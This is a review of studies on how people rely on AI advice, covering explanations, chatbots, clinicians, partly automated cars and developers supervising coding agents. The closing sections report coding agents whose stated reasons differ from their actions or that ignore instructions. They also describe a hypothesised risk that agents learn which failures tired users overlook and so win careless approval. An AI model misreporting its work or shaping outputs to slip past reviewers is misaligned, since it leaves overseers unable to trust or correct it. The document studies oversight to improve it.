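Explanations leave users to decide whether to check the advice. An alternative, *cognitive forcing*, makes users think before they see or accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared the two approaches with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

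Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. Results did not differ significantly among these three kinds of forcing, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
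| Right choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choices when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row is calculated from the first two, using the AI's 75% accuracy. In every 100 decisions, forcing people to think produced about five more right choices when the AI was wrong and about four fewer when it was right. It replaced some misuse with disuse and left total accuracy almost unchanged. This is worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

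Forcing people to think first also recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad advice. When the AI was wrong, they chose correctly 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people working without the AI.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted the AI more and liked it better did worse when the AI was wrong. Forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. The 30-second version adds 50 minutes to every 100 decisions, time that an operator with other duties may not have.

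### The verifiability hypothesis

To account for the mixed results, Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A highlighted path through a maze does this. A list of the factors that most influenced a prediction, such as a defendant's age and prior arrests, describes how the model reached its answer but does not show whether the answer is right.

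On this view, faithfulness matters little for individual decisions. A path that leads out of the maze shows that the answer is correct, even if the model found the exit in some other way. A faithful explanation may still help an engineer who is debugging the model.

Fok and Weld classified 29 comparisons from earlier experiments, looking for *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. People and AIs achieved it in all five comparisons where the explanation allowed verification, but not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three, people did as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score.

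The pattern is striking, but it depends partly on which explanations Fok and Weld judged to allow verification. They presumably made those judgments knowing how each experiment had turned out. They counted an interactive written rationale for questions about a long text as verifiable, but not a fixed rationale for a similar task. Classifying the explanations before collecting the data would make the test fairer.

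The maze experiments also suggest that verifiability alone is not enough. Written directions and highlighting describe the same path, so a patient person can verify the answer from either, but only highlighting reduced overreliance. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree, which brings the hypothesis close to the simple model of checking.

They also distinguish two ways to judge reliance. *Outcome-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. *Strategy-graded* reliance is appropriate if relying on the advice was sensible given what the person knew. Suppose an operator has five seconds to respond to an adviser that is right 99% of the time. Accepting its occasional wrong answer is inappropriate by outcome but perhaps not by strategy. Hit rates and correct rejection rates measure only outcomes, so they can make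 reasonable operators look careless.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants agreed with 33 of ChatGPT's 34 correct first answers and 9 of its 13 incorrect ones. They then sent follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong, but their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases.

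The main experiment had 308 American adults, who each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The chatbot's answers came from real language models. Some included an explanation, some had links to three sources, and some had both. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had answered wrongly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

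| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct decisions | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| c | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |

The last three rows follow from the first two. Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, as Bansal and colleagues had found. Sources alone made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a remedy for overtrust should. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the improvement on wrong answers.

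Even so, no group did much better than chance. Sensitivity was negative without sources because the questions were misleading and people found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones. Kim and colleagues gave no feedback, so participants could not learn that the chatbot was wrong half the time.

Sources fit the verifiability hypothesis well. The links were real and mostly accurate even when the chatbot's answer was wrong, so they gave readers independent evidence, like command's messages in the convoy task. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When a wrong answer came with sources and no explanation, people opened a link 28% of the time. If only those who clicked changed their minds, their acceptance of wrong answers must have fallen by about 36 percentage points to produce the overall drop of ten points. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers,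 even when the chatbot was wrong.

Explanations that contradict their own answers are a harder case for the hypothesis. The chatbot wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers could see that this is about half without following a link. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves in this way, and people still accepted those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions helped, but with only three such questions, part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

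### Reasoning traces and expressed doubt

A reasoning model's chain of thought gives the user more to check but also more to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared four kinds of trace in separate user studies. Raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 required more mental effort and caused more frustration than summaries, explanations written afterwards, or algorithmically generated reasoning known to be correct.

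Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) had similar complaints when they tried to find errors in reasoning traces. They found the traces long, repetitive and hard to follow when the model went back and corrected itself. Some read the opening plan closely, while others looked for key assumptions. They used the trace to identify what to check, but to decide whether a step was right, they searched the web or compared the step with what they already knew.

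*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which highlighting the key parts of a chain of thought helped people recognise right answers but could also make wrong ones persuasive.

The best evidence on experts comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

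| | Diagnosis only | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's accuracy | 75% | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 25.0% to 30.6% | 63.3% to 80.0% | 30.4% |

Where the table gives a range, the two figures are for wrong diagnoses with correct and incorrect explanations. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

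Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors. The last row doesn't support this, since radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right on one more of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, which could account for a good part of the 7.2-point advantage over the bare diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, so the advantage may have come mostly from more accurate advice.

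Showing alternatives in a ranked list may not prevent overtrust. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list. Radiologists still usually accepted the first choice.

A model could also indicate when its answers are uncertain. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that language models tend to sound confident and can't yet reliably signal uncertainty. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* also cites an experiment in which changing how certain an answer sounded changed how much people relied on it. But in Buçinca and colleagues' meal task, participants who saw an explanation and, whenever the AI was unsure, its confidence did not perform significantly differently from those who saw only the explanation.

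Some researchers measure the effect of reasoning traces by asking people what they would do. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants rate how much they would rely on a piece of reasoning and whether they would verify it first. These ratings measure something closer to trust than to reliance. Many people who say they would check an answer might never open a source, as was the case for most of Kim and colleagues' participants.

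### Plans shown before an agent acts

An AI agent can show its plan before it starts. A plan is the closest thing in these experiments to a full layered report because it shows what the agent intends to do next. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 crowd workers and an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those of 2026. The assistant handled six simulated errands, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, with good plans for three and flawed plans for the other three.

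Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result. As a group, the 127 people who could not edit the plan showed no ability to tell good plans from flawed ones, trusting each kind about 87% of the time.

Flawed plans did not always fail. One, for paying a credit card bill, succeeded in about three-quarters of cases. Another put two currency trades into a single step, and the assistant carried out only one of them, so the plan failed every time unless someone edited it.

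The assistant could also fail after making a good plan. Its plan for a trip to Japan met every requirement, and 81% of those who couldn't edit the plan trusted it. But the assistant then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded only about 5% of the time when it acted without supervision, and about 23% of the time when users approved each action. Mitchell and colleagues mention that software developers make a similar assumption when they treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

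Editing is a kind of forced reflection, since people have to work on the plan before the agent can act, but it did not make their trust better match the plan's quality. Editors fixed a few of the faulty currency plans, raising success from zero to 10–13%, but they damaged good plans. On the alarm-setting task, which the assistant could do almost perfectly, success fell from about 92% to about 79%. Taking part in planning also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

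### A dashboard and a chat interface for drone alerts

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a task that looks more like an operator's. A learned model had flagged possible cyberattacks on drones, and participants later reviewed 20 of its alerts to decide whether each verdict was right. The model was right on 14 and wrong on six. The 57 participants had experience with AI but were not necessarily drone operators.

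One group saw only the verdicts. A second group had a dashboard that showed which features influenced each verdict, what would have changed it, and how altering the data affected it. A third group could get the same information by asking questions in a chat, where a language model put the results into plain prose.

Participants gave a judgment before and after using the interface, which allows two finer measures of appropriate reliance. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Unlike hit and correct rejection rates, these measures separate people who changed their answer to match the advice from people who already agreed with it.

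| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both interfaces improved accuracy, but people using the chat interface scored barely above the 0.70 they would have got by accepting every one of the model's verdicts. When they were right and the model was wrong, they gave up their own view almost nine times in ten.

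If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the agreement and accuracy figures also give rough acceptance rates. People with no explanation accepted about 76% of correct verdicts and 70% of wrong ones. The rates were about 93% and 70% with the dashboard, and about 93% and 80% with the chat. The dashboard's effect resembles that of the fuller display in the Australian vehicle experiments, which raised the hit rate without changing the rate of wrong acceptances. The dashboard's low self-reliance score can still be accurate if the dashboard led some people to drop correct doubts while helping others find errors they had missed.

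Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent prose made the advice easier to accept without inspecting the data. That is plausible, but they tested only whether the three groups differed overall, not whether chat was worse than the dashboard. Each person's self-reliance score is based on at most six alerts. The test statistic for self-reliance looks several times too large for 57 people with such varied scores, perhaps because the analysis treated repeated scores from one person as independent. The comparison is best treated as preliminary until a larger experiment tests it.

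### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether professionals notice when a model's reasons make no sense. In the study, 457 clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They saw some cases without AI and others with predictions from either a standard model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Some clinicians also saw an explanation showing which parts of the patient's image had influenced the model.

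Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided level when they used the standard model with its explanations. With the biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points. Explanations did not significantly reduce this harm, even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed the model attending to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

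Explanations that expose a model's reasons failed here, even though this was close to the best case for them. The result supports Fok and Weld's distinction between exposing a process and verifying an answer, because a doctor can use an irrelevant highlight as a reason to doubt the model but not to determine whether the patient has pneumonia. Clinicians may also not have understood the highlights, in which case presentation was part of the problem.

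Experience offers some protection against following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

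In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions with AI support and mostly kept to their own judgment. They were specialists doing a familiar visual task, so they could check the AI against their own reading of the image. By contrast, the participants in a 2026 pilot, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, were mainly nurses, and they accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they trusted those recommendations less on average.

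### How closely these tasks resemble supervising a system

Most of these experiments consist of separate decisions, in which someone reads a question, sees the advice and answers. An operator supervises a process that continues whether or not anyone is watching, and a missed error can affect what happens later. The errand assistant comes closest to this because it acted in sequence, but it waited for approval in the conditions where people supervised its steps. None of the experiments tested whether people knew which mode a system was in, so they don't show whether explanations help operators keep track of changes in a learned system's behaviour.

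Participants also had no other tasks, whereas complacency typically appears when people are busy. People who overlook a contradiction in a one-paragraph answer will probably not do better in a busy control room. But crowd workers earn more per hour by finishing quickly and lose little by being wrong, so they may check less than professionals responsible for patients or aircraft.

The advisers made far more mistakes than most deployed automation would. Even the maze adviser was wrong a fifth of the time. Researchers need frequent errors to measure how people respond to them, but an operator who sees one error in several hundred outputs has more reason to stop checking. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how well people judge doubtful answers than of whether they keep checking a system that is nearly always right.

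Some researchers are moving towards more realistic tasks. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians received an AI's suggestions by voice during a simulated consultation, while they were still questioning the patient and forming their own hypotheses. Like operators, they had to judge the advice as they worked.

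## Observation of learned systems in use: cars and software agents

Unlike most participants in experiments, drivers of partly automated cars and developers who use coding agents supervise learned systems in their daily lives. The evidence about them is harder to interpret, because nobody assigned them to different displays and many of the records come from the companies that make the products.

### A learned system inside scripted modes

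In partial driving automation, the car steers and controls speed, while the driver must watch the road and take over when the automation fails. Such cars generally use learned perception within a set of scripted modes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the modes of BlueCruise, the system in Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E.

| | Hands-required mode | Hands-free mode |
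|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Most roads with clear lane markings | Highways that Ford has mapped and approved |
| What the car monitors | Force on the steering wheel, and gaze | Gaze |
| Top speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |

Each mode has its own icon on the instrument panel, but the mode can change without the driver requesting it. If a driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car switches to hands-required mode. Airliners have similar indirect mode changes.

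A driver can't predict from the mode alone how the car will respond to an obstacle, because the response also depends on a rule that the owner's manual doesn't mention. Above 65 mph, the cruise control ignores any stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this rule because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking for them would endanger the traffic behind.

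The separate emergency braking system acts only when the radar and camera together give high confidence that there is a hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the system to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. A display could accurately show the cruise control's limit each time the car passed 65 mph, but the braking system has no such threshold to show because its confidence varies with the scene.

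### What drivers expect of the automation

Some owners badly misjudge what their car's automation can do. In a 2024 survey cited by the NTSB, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, questioned owners of partly automated cars from three manufacturers. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more things unrelated to driving.

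The on-road studies that the NTSB reviews mostly measured distraction rather than mode errors. Several found that drivers used phones and screens more and looked away from the road for longer with partial automation on than when driving manually. In a 2025 study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers of cars that required hands on the wheel triggered a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph.

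Drivers choose when to switch the automation on and probably favour easy stretches of road, where they would also be more relaxed driving by hand. The easier road may therefore explain some of the extra distraction. Comparing generations of one manufacturer's system is somewhat more informative. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found considerably more secondary activity with the later generation, which could steer for longer without interruption. Endsley's automation conundrum predicts this pattern.

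Less polished steering may reduce overtrust. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with the system, although the car kept less exactly to the centre of its lane. The NTSB suggests that drivers can feel these imperfections and rely on the system less. If so, the steering wheel gives drivers a rough indication of the system's state even when they are looking elsewhere, though it can't do this in a hands-free car.

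### The San Antonio crash

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver, who was heavily intoxicated, died. The road was straight, dry and lit, and a driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes just in time to miss the Honda. The timeline below is based on the NTSB's analysis of the car's data.

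| Time before impact | What the car did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 minutes | Changed modes several times, and twice displayed a prompt to hold the wheel | Put force on the wheel within 2 seconds both times |
| 29 seconds | Gave a visual and audible alert to look at the road | Had looked away for at least 5 seconds |
| About 12 seconds | The Honda came into the line of sight | Not recorded |
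| 8 seconds | Gave another visual and audible alert | Had again looked away for at least 5 seconds |
| Last 5 seconds | Classed the driver as attentive and gave no distraction alert | Looked at the centre screen for 4 seconds in total and the road for 1 |
| Impact | Was travelling at 74.7 mph, without braking | Did not brake or steer |

The driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station and later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

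The driver does not seem to have been confused about the mode. The driver responded promptly to both earlier prompts to hold the wheel, which came when the car switched from hands-free to hands-required mode. The driver also told police that BlueCruise was on when the car crashed.

The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted because of overreliance on the automation. It cited the long glances away, the two alerts and evidence that the driver understood the system. Its definition of overreliance includes using automation without monitoring it properly, so the gaze records alone largely support the finding. They are weaker evidence of overtrust, because people also crash while looking at screens in cars they are steering, and the records can't show what this driver would have done without BlueCruise.

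The NTSB also ruled out inexperience with the car, which the driver had bought new and driven for nearly 12,000 miles. But the driver could have learned the 65 mph rule from experience only by having already come up behind a stationary vehicle at speed. A driver can know that a system has limits and still expect it to brake for a stopped car.

Investigators also cannot tell whether the car detected the Honda, because the module that should have recorded this saved nothing. The car may have missed the Honda, or its sensors may have detected it and the cruise control ignored it as designed. A better camera would help in the first case but not the second.

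The driver later told Ford that they had been paying attention to the road and did not recall any alerts, although the car had given two in the last half-minute. Surveys of drivers and pilots also depend on this kind of recall.

Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was largely of the design, because the driver-monitoring system worked as Ford had designed it to.

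### Object displays, hands-on warnings and gaze monitoring

Cars use several methods to keep drivers involved, but only one, a display of detected objects, gives drivers information about the automation. Hands-on warnings and gaze monitoring give the car information about the driver, which Lyons would call robot-of-human transparency.

| | What it tells the driver | What it measures | How it can fail |
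|---|---|---|---|
| Display of detected objects | What the car has registered around it | Nothing about the driver | The driver doesn't look, or the car registers an object but doesn't act on it |
| Hands-on warning | "Hold the wheel" | Force on the steering wheel | The driver holds the wheel but isn't watching |
| Gaze monitoring | "Look at the road" | Direction of the eyes and head | The driver faces the road without taking it in |

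Measuring force on the wheel is a poor way to detect attention. During the drive that ended in an earlier fatal crash in Williston, Florida, Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. Drivers can also defeat some systems by attaching a weight to the wheel.

Gaze monitoring is more direct, but its effectiveness depends heavily on the rule for when to warn the driver. The Mach-E gave an alert after a driver looked away for 5 continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road normally restarted the count. A driver could therefore alternate indefinitely between looking at a screen for 4.8 seconds and glancing up for 0.2 seconds without getting an alert, with their eyes off the road 96% of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel more than 500 feet between glances.

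Brief glances are a particular problem when hazards are rare. In a 2022 laboratory experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, which the NTSB cites, people who saw short clips of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one. Hazards are also rare for a driver on a quiet highway at night.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets a stricter standard for its top ratings. The car must alert the driver when they look away for 3 seconds, or when shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within any 30. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. In San Antonio, with the 3-second limit, the last alert would have come at least 2 seconds earlier, when the car was about 220 feet further from the Honda. The alert might still have failed, because the driver had already gone back to the screen after two earlier alerts.

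A second BlueCruise crash, a week after the one in San Antonio, exposed a different weakness. A Mach-E travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia hit two stopped cars and killed both their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol. The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last 5 seconds, but its camera image showed a hand holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators repeated this position in an identical car, the system classed looking at a phone as looking at the road.

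Even perfect gaze monitoring would not show drivers what they most need to look for. A driver who looks up after an alert sees a car ahead and has to work out whether it is moving and whether the automation will brake. An alert that included "stopped vehicle ahead, not braking" would give the driver both facts, but the car could issue it only if it had detected the vehicle.

The NTSB asked Ford to make its monitoring detect repeated short glances and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. It also asked for federal driver-monitoring requirements and guidelines for designing systems that keep drivers engaged. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened an investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering four crashes and three deaths. At the end of March 2026, NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations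 pending, according to Shepardson of Reuters.

### Warning drivers when the cameras cannot see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does more of the driving than BlueCruise but still requires a driver to supervise. It relies on cameras alone, which work badly in glare, fog and dust, so Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has degraded. This is a basic form of forecast, because it warns the driver that the system may soon perform badly.

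In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of that software to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system either did not detect that its view was impaired or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In additional crashes identified in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

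The system flags only some of its errors, so drivers may take the lack of a warning as a sign that it is working properly. Tesla began work on an improved version of the software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. The company judged that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, bears directly on the mode problem. It says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. FSD could be on, and correctly shown as on, while unable to detect a car ahead. The agency asks Tesla to list the visibility conditions that make the system disengage and those that it can't recognise. Tesla can answer the first part from its rules, but a complete answer to the second would have to include failures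 it has not yet found.

NHTSA also wants re-creations of what the car's screen displayed before each crash, and images of the path the system planned to take. Comparing them could show whether the screen gave the driver a useful clue. If a vehicle was missing from both the screen and the system's plan, an attentive driver could have noticed that the screen didn't show it. If the vehicle was on the screen but the planned path ran through it, the screen would have been falsely reassuring. In either case, the driver would have had to check the screen by looking away from a road that was already hard to see.

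The visibility case is one of several NHTSA investigations of Tesla cars. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, such as driving through red lights. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2025) reported that the investigation involved 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* counted the visibility case as the third FSD investigation under way in March 2026. In June, NHTSA opened another inquiry after a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told deputies an automated driving assistance system was in use.

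### Why crash counts are hard to compare

Since July 2021, manufacturers have had to report certain crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. This 70-fold difference doesn't measure how dangerous the systems are relative to each other, because the companies learn of crashes in different ways. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, which was the source of 83% of its reports. Ford's data programmes don't transmit whether an airbag has gone off. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

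Tesla's count may also be too low. The company told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting.

Even a complete count of crashes would have to be divided by the miles driven, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles its cars drive each month in each mode. Crash rates per mile can also mislead unless the roads, weather and drivers are similar. Suppose drivers have 20 crashes per 100 million miles with the automation on and 40 with it off, but use it only on motorways, where people driving by hand have 15. The automation then raises the risk on motorways by a third, although it seems to halve the risk when all roads are counted together.

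Crash investigators also depend on the manufacturer's help. The NTSB needed Ford to retrieve and decrypt the BlueCruise data, and without those data it could not have established that the system was on in either crash. US rules do not require cars to record how partial automation was operating. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, which would often include that information.

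### How developers supervise coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that plans changes to software, edits files and runs commands. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents such as Claude Code and Cline at work. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents daily. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight.

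| Oversight work | What developers do | Problems they described |
|---|---|---|
| Control beforehand | Limit what the agent may do and write standing instructions about the project | They feel they have little control and don't know how the agent reasons |
| Planning with the agent | Draft and question a plan, and divide the task into small parts | They can't tell how much detail the agent needs |
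| Monitoring during the work | Skim logs and reasoning, and stop the agent if necessary | The agent's account can differ from what it does, and correcting it midway often fails |
| Review afterwards | Read the changed code and run tests | The code is unfamiliar, and each fix may require another full review |

Much of this oversight happens before the agent acts. Developers found that a vague request left the agent to make its own decisions, sometimes inconsistently, and that small tasks were easier to check. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely alone.

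The agents gave plenty of reasoning, but developers seldom read it while the agent was working, and most never sought it out. They were more likely to notice trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, much as pilots notice automation surprises. One developer estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and sounded just as confident when it was wrong.

Developers reviewed the results more carefully when more was at stake. One who worked on a large existing system read and approved every line. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration. The simple model of checking predicts this difference, since an error in a prototype does little harm.

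### Shortcuts in reviewing an agent's work

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts. Developers judged an agent's work by its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for obvious problems, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary because developers had too much material to manage, but some are much safer than others.

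Judging an agent's work by its plan is misleading when the agent makes a good plan but then fails, as the errand assistant did. Skimming is similarly misleading when developers only compare the agent's actions with its stated reasons, because the two can match even if the agent misunderstood the request. One developer was satisfied on seeing that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said".

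Tests are better because they provide evidence from outside the agent's account. But if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misreading of the request, and the tests will still pass. One developer sensibly concluded that people who stop reading the code should take full responsibility for the tests.

Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Using the same prompt makes shared errors more likely. Suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time. Both will be wrong in 1% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 10% if the errors all come from an ambiguity in the prompt. In the second case, their agreement adds no evidence that the answer is right.

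Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest of the four, because developers do it when they are least able to catch a mistake. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought it "looked legit", which would look like a thorough review in a log.

The sample was small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers and sells coding agents. The developers may also have described their habits as more careful than they were, although they admitted to plenty of shortcuts. They mostly gave agents small tasks, so the lack of monitoring may have been reasonable, but it would be more worrying with an agent that worked unattended for hours.

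### Permission settings as modes

Coding agents also have scripted modes around a learned model. A planning mode makes the agent propose changes without carrying them out. Permission settings are also modes, since they determine which actions need approval. An agent told to "clean up the old log files" may propose deleting them, ask for approval, or delete them right away, depending on these settings.

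Developers can also limit an agent by writing "never delete log files" in its instructions. This offers a weaker guarantee than a setting, though the two look similar. If ordinary code enforces a list of forbidden commands, the agent can't run them. An instruction in plain language is one more input to the model, and a developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off "on a tangent". A display could truthfully report which commands the code forbids, but it could report only that an instruction exists, not that the agent will obey it.

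The interviews don't show whether people lose track of these modes. Some developers knew little about their settings. One used "agentic mode" because it was the default and had barely looked at the configuration. Another worked with an agent that a different team had set up, and didn't know which model it used. Similar gaps in knowledge contributed to mode errors in cockpits. But none of the problems the developers described involved expecting an agent to ask first when it was set to act without asking.

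Researchers could test for such errors by interrupting developers at random moments, asking whether the agent could delete a file without approval, and comparing the answer with the actual setting. A wrong answer would show that the developer had lost mode awareness before the lapse caused damage.

### Will people adapt to agents?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents tend to weaken human oversight even when a person formally approves every step. An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool output faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users tire and approve without looking. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they gradually lose the skill needed to spot mistakes. Their argument updates one that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983.

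Software agents can encourage overtrust in a way that scripted automation could not, because developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI models. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training may favour agents that write that way, which would make careless approval even more likely. An agent might also learn which failures users tend to overlook. The paper presents this loop as a risk, not as something researchers have observed from start to finish.

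One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines and autocomplete, and learn when an agent needs watching. The early studies would then describe a transitional period. The interviews give this some support, since developers had already learned to split tasks, plan in advance and forbid certain actions, in some cases after a bad experience.

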